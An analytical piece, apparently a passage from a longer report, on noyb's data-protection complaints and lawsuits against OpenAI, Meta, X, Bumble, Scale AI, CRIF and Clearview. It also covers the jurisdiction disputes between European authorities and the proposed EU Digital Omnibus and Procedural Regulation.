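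Italy's authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT in 2023, when OpenAI had no European establishment and every national authority could act. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over, among other things, the legal basis for training and an unreported data breach. On 18 March 2026 the Rome tribunal annulled the fine because the Garante had lost jurisdiction nine months before it decided. According to PPC Land, the tribunal's reasoning follows a 2019 EDPB opinion that if a company acquires a main establishment in the EU before the authority makes a final decision, the case moves to the lead authority there.

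The Garante had argued that the move affects only continuing violations, and that completed ones stay with the original authority. The court disagreed because an authority would then have to examine the merits to find out whether it was allowed to examine them. The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary notes that the Garante's decision had been the only final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period.

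The Italian tribunal's ruling strengthens the case for Dublin to decide the complaints, because the dates are less favourable to noyb than they were to the Garante. But the ruling does not bind the DSB, and its reasoning fits poorly with the YouTube case, which the DSB decided even though Google had moved responsibility to Ireland while the case was pending. The YouTube case differs, however, in that the DPC had declined it.

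The best argument for deciding these complaints in Vienna is the DSB's own decision of 8 October 2025 in the Microsoft 365 Education case. Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was in charge of the product in Europe. The DSB rejected this because Microsoft made the relevant decisions in the United States. According to noyb's summary, minor decisions in Ireland to adapt a product for the EU do not shift responsibility there. Microsoft told Notebookcheck that the product met all data protection standards and that it would review the decision.

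The DSB rejected the Irish argument again in a second decision, which noyb published in January 2026. It found that Microsoft had placed tracking cookies on the pupil's device without consent and gave the company four weeks to stop. noyb had filed both Microsoft complaints in June 2024, within about two months of its complaint against OpenAI. The DSB decided both Microsoft complaints, though far later than the six-month legal deadline.

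The Rome dispute was about what happens to a pending case once a company has its main establishment in Ireland, while the Vienna dispute was about whether an Irish subsidiary has enough decision-making power to count as a main establishment. The Vienna case, against Microsoft, also had stronger ties to Austria because the complaint named a school and the education ministry along with the company.

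Therefore, noyb's argument depends on whether OpenAI's Irish company really decides how ChatGPT uses personal data. A change in the terms of service shows who provides the chatbot, but not who designs it or chooses its training data. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher who had filed his own complaint about ChatGPT in Poland, told ITPro that the American headquarters makes the substantial decisions. If he is right, OpenAI's case closely resembles Microsoft's. The DSB named Ireland as OpenAI's main establishment less than four weeks after receiving the complaint, and noyb's log records no investigation of who decides what. The DSB may have had good evidence from OpenAI, but it should have to show that evidence.

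Even with the DPC as lead authority, the DSB keeps some influence. On 29 January 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed an action by the DPC over older noyb complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The DPC had argued that the EDPB could not order it to investigate additional issues. The court held that other authorities may object to the scope of an investigation and that the EDPB may then order a wider one. If the DPC's draft decision on Schrems's access request did not address the incorrect date of birth, the DSB could object.

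### Later complaints

noyb filed its second complaint against OpenAI in Norway on 20 March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of it was true, but the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town were correct. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) asks for the deletion of the output, changes to the model and a fine.

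The harm is much more obvious than with a wrong birthday, but by the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had started searching the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb argues that the false data may still be inside the model and that the GDPR covers internal data too. It will be hard to prove that the data is still there unless OpenAI gives access to what it holds. The Norwegian authority sent the case to Ireland, where it was still pending when noyb published its annual report in August 2026.

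Two more recent disputes concern companies further along the supply chain. In June 2025 noyb complained to the DSB about Bumble, a dating app that uses ChatGPT to write opening messages from people's profiles. According to noyb, Bumble shows users a banner with an "Okay" button that looks like a request for consent, but the company relies on legitimate interest instead. The complainant's profile included sexual orientation, and the GDPR requires explicit consent for such data. noyb also says Bumble did not properly answer an access request.

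On 27 October 2026 noyb and its partners filed five complaints against Scale AI, two of them in Austria. The American company runs Outlier, a platform where more than 900,000 freelancers write prompts and rate answers to train AI models. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) accuses the company of tracking workers invasively and making them go through biometric checks to get paid. *Beschwerde von Datenschutz-NGOs* (Bergt, 2026) also reports the complaints. If Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, the Austrian Data Protection Authority (DSB) can decide the two Austrian complaints itself.

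The table gives the last known status of each complaint. No authority has reported a final decision on any of them.

| Company and filing date | Main claim | What the DSB did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 29 April 2024 | Wrong date of birth; incomplete access to data | Tried conciliation, then denied having sole jurisdiction | With a DPC complaint-handling unit since January 2025 |
| Meta, 6 June 2024 | AI training on user data without consent | Refused urgency procedure; sent the case to Ireland | With the DPC since 30 August 2024 |
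| X, 12 August 2024 | AI training on user data without consent or proper notice | Refused urgency procedure; started cooperation with Ireland | With the DPC; last log entry June 2025 |
| OpenAI, 20 March 2025 (Norway) | Invented murder conviction | Not involved | With the DPC |
| Bumble, June 2025 | Profile data sent to ChatGPT without consent | No decision yet | Pending at the DSB in noyb's 2025 annual report |
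| Scale AI, 27 October 2026 (two in Austria) | Tracking and biometric checks of workers | No step reported yet | Newly filed |

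## Class actions, criminal complaints and changes to EU law

noyb does not have to wait for Dublin. In its annual report for 2025, noyb calls collective redress its "primary new approach to enforcement". The main attraction is that a lawsuit skips the one-stop shop. noyb isn't alone in this. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Face New Legal Challenges in Europe Over GDPR* (2025) describes consumer groups in several countries turning to such lawsuits out of frustration with slow and uncertain enforcement by the authorities.

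### Injunctions and damages

noyb's status as a qualified entity rests on an EU directive of 2020. Ireland designated it on 11 October 2024, according to Mondaq's *What To Expect* (2025), and Austria approved it the same year. The Irish law covers infringements from 25 June 2023 onwards. That is too late for the launch of ChatGPT but early enough for Meta's AI training.

A qualified entity can seek an injunction ordering a company to stop a practice, without a mandate from individual consumers or proof that anyone suffered harm. It can also bring a redress action for money. In Austria, each person has to join that action individually, and the court has to decide what the damage is worth. An injunction suit suspends the limitation period for damages claims, so noyb can seek an injunction before it pursues damages.

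Ireland caps the fee for joining a representative action at €25 per consumer. According to Matheson's *Consumer representative actions second Irish qualified entity designated*, that is too little to fund a case unless an extremely large number of people join.

### The letter to Meta

On 14 May 2025, thirteen days before Meta was due to start training AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram data, noyb sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. It wanted Meta to ask users for consent instead of leaving them to object. noyb argued that Meta would have enough data to learn European languages even if only 10% of users agreed, and that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models without any social media data. If Meta refused, noyb might seek an injunction. noyb said that if it won, Meta would have to delete any illegally trained model, and would have to delete the whole model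 if European data were mixed with other data. Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data for AI training* (2025) reported that Meta replied it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules".

noyb relies heavily on a CJEU judgment of 2023 (C-252/21), which held that Meta could not use legitimate interest to justify personalised advertising. Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), made the same argument in its own letter to Meta. The court's reasoning was that users could not reasonably expect Meta to use their data for such advertising, and one can say that about AI training too. But personalised advertising requires a profile of each user, while a language model mostly learns general patterns from many people's posts. A court could well weigh the two differently.

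On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia an interim injunction against Meta's AI training. The court considered the main legal question and provisionally found that Meta was pursuing a legitimate aim that it could not have achieved as effectively by less intrusive means, and that users could keep their posts out by objecting or making them private. In August the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected an application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because it saw no urgency. Neither court held a full trial, so another court could still reach a different result.

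noyb itself has not reported suing Meta. In August 2026, fifteen months after the letter, its annual report still described it as "assessing" whether to do so.

The letter got attention mainly because noyb calculated that Meta would have to pay €200 billion if it owed €500 to each of its roughly 400 million monthly users in Europe. To award that much, a court would have to find the training unlawful and accept that every user had suffered damage. The CJEU ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that an infringement of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Losing control of one's data can count as damage, but in November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for it, in a case about data scraped from Facebook. At that rate, noyb's total would be €40 billion.

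The €200 billion figure is more useful as a threat than as an estimate, because it also assumes that all 400 million users would claim. If 1% claimed €500 each, the total would be €2 billion. Some users would have no claim, because Meta said it would use only adults' public content and people's conversations with its AI, and would exclude anyone who objected.

### CRIF as the test case

noyb is trying out the method on a smaller company, the Austrian credit agency CRIF. noyb says CRIF holds the names, birth dates and addresses of almost all adults in Austria and scores their creditworthiness, in 90% of cases from little more than address, gender and age. Banks, mobile phone operators and electricity suppliers use the scores to decide whom to accept as a customer. More than 2,400 people gave noyb copies of their CRIF data, which contained over 28,000 scores. Men scored significantly worse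 than women, and people in cities worse than people in the country.

On 9 June 2026 noyb filed for an injunction, which MLex's *Credit agency CRIF faces Noyb legal action over Austrian ‘shadow registry’* (2026) also reported. A separate damages action is to follow. noyb expects about €500 per person and covers the costs itself. Participants pay a €39 fee only if they win, deducted from their compensation.

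noyb had already tried the complaint route. In March 2021 it complained to the DSB that CRIF was buying addresses from AZ Direct, a company that trades in addresses for advertising. It won before the DSB and again before the Federal Administrative Court, but says both companies refused to apply the rulings on what the data could be used for. If so, the trouble with complaints goes beyond delay, since a company can lose one and carry on.

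On 12 August 2026 the Austrian Supreme Court ruled against CRIF in several cases that the Viennese lawyer Robert Haupt had brought independently of noyb. According to noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026), credit agencies must not collect personal data from an address publisher that processes the data for marketing. This confirms a key allegation in noyb's lawsuit before the first hearing.

noyb announced that the way was now clear for its class action, which is premature. The judgments concern where CRIF got its data. They do not establish that people are owed €500, and noyb itself had predicted in June that the parties would argue about admissibility through several courts before any judge considered the damages. In an undated letter to its customers, CRIF maintains that neither the DSB nor the courts have ever objected to its scoring procedure. That may be true even after August, since a court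 can forbid a source of data without ruling on the formula.

The CRIF case should show whether Austrian courts will award damages to large groups for the misuse of data. But because CRIF is an Austrian company, the case won't show whether a court in Vienna would hear a case against Meta or OpenAI. noyb says it can seek injunctions in various countries, not only where a company has its headquarters. It may soon have to argue this in Germany, where it sent the credit agency SCHUFA a cease-and-desist letter in August 2026 over old records it says SCHUFA should have erased, according to PPC Land's *SCHUFA faces injunction over shadow database on 69 million consumers* (2026).

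### The criminal complaint against Clearview AI

The American company Clearview AI has collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet, and its customers can upload a picture of a face to find out whose it is. The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities fined it roughly €100 million in total, and the DSB also considered its conduct illegal. Clearview did not challenge these decisions. According to noyb, it ignores them, and the authorities have found no way to enforce their fines and bans against a company in the United States.

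In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview with Austrian prosecutors. Article 84 GDPR allows countries to add their own penalties, and section 63 of the Austrian Data Protection Act makes some misuse of personal data a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Prosecutors can act against managers personally and use EU-wide criminal procedures, so travelling to Europe might become risky for Clearview's executives.

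The offence is narrow, however. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused meant to enrich themselves unlawfully or to harm the people concerned. They would also have to show that Clearview obtained the data unlawfully and that people had a legitimate interest in keeping that data secret. Clearview could answer that the photos were on public websites. noyb's annual report of August 2026 mentions no charges or other result.

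This route is probably of little use against OpenAI or Meta. Both have subsidiaries in Ireland from which an authority can collect a fine, and noyb's difficulty there is getting a decision.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may change the law before anyone decides noyb's complaints about AI training. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its stated purpose is to lower companies' compliance costs, with savings of €5 billion by 2029. A new Article 88c would state that developing or operating an AI system can be a legitimate interest, the legal ground Meta and X already rely on. The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomes the legal certainty this would provide and does not see a fundamental change of policy.

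The Commission also wanted to let AI developers process sensitive data, such as data on health or sexual orientation, and to let companies refuse access requests that serve purposes other than data protection. Schmidl, the head of the DSB, said in the authority's newsletter (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) that an omnibus usually contains only technical adjustments and that this one went well beyond them. He expected negotiations to take at least two to three years.

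The member states first rejected the AI clause and later accepted it. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the clause on condition that lawmakers add safeguards, Agence Europe (2026) reported. A draft of 15 April left it out, and it was still missing in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In September a leaked draft showed that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, had put it back as Article 88bis. On 21 October the member states agreed on a negotiating position that includes the clause, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

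*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. The AI clause was probably not Germany's reason. Germany had wanted an impact assessment and disliked parts of the cookie rules, and noyb counts it among the clause's supporters.

noyb called the Irish draft a "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026), its statement of 21 September. It objects that the clause would presume that an AI company's interests outweigh people's rights, even for people who have never been its customers and for data they entered decades ago. It expects American companies to gain most, because few European ones have as much data or capital. It also points out that many of these companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. After the vote in October, noyb added that the safeguards in the text, such as the right to object, merely repeat duties that already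 apply. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), said the agreement was "maintaining high standards for data privacy".

KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the clause as allowing AI companies to process data on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) GDPR. That article requires companies to weigh their interests against people's rights. If that requirement stays, noyb exaggerates when it says the processing would be lawful automatically. But noyb still has reason to worry, because judges would find it harder to rule against AI training once lawmakers had expressly named it as a legitimate purpose.

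None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. noyb says in trend's *Datenschützer Schrems warnt vor EU-Plänen* (2026) that much of the centre-right European People's Party supports the clause, while the centre-left and many members further right oppose it. noyb hopes the CJEU will annul the clause if it passes.

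For the pending complaints against Meta and X, the clause would probably affect the remedy more than the verdict. Unless lawmakers make it retroactive, the DPC would have to judge past training by the law in force at the time, but an order to stop future training would have to follow the new law. noyb could therefore win a finding that Meta broke the law in 2025 without getting the training stopped.

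The complaint about Bumble is more vulnerable to the changes in EU law because the clause covers operating AI as well as developing it, and the Commission's exception for sensitive data might cover the complainant's sexual orientation. The complaints against OpenAI are less vulnerable because they concern accuracy and access to data. However, according to noyb, a German position paper proposed largely abolishing the rights to information and correction for AI systems. OpenAI might also invoke the limit on access requests by arguing that Schrems asked for his data in order to campaign.

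### The Procedural Regulation

The EU has already passed another law, the GDPR Procedural Regulation, which sets deadlines for cross-border cases from April 2027. The lead authority normally gets fifteen months to produce a draft decision, plus up to twelve more in complex cases. Simple cases can go through a shorter procedure limited to twelve months. If these deadlines had applied to noyb's complaint against Meta, which the DSB forwarded to Dublin on 30 August 2024, even the longest, counted from that day, would have expired at the end of November 2026.

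noyb is unhappy with the regulation all the same. It says the Commission's proposal of 2023 contained excessively long deadlines and overly complex procedures, and would have largely removed complainants from their own cases. Parliament and the Council restored some of their rights, but noyb still expects more confusion than speed. Fifteen months is certainly long next to Austria's six, but the Austrian limit does not run in cross-border cases, so for most of noyb's complaints the real comparison is with no deadline at all.

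The complaints against OpenAI, Meta and X already in Dublin may not benefit from the new rules for investigations. The Commission's proposal applied those rules only to complaints filed after the regulation took effect. Refiling the existing complaints would be risky because of Austria's one-year time limit.
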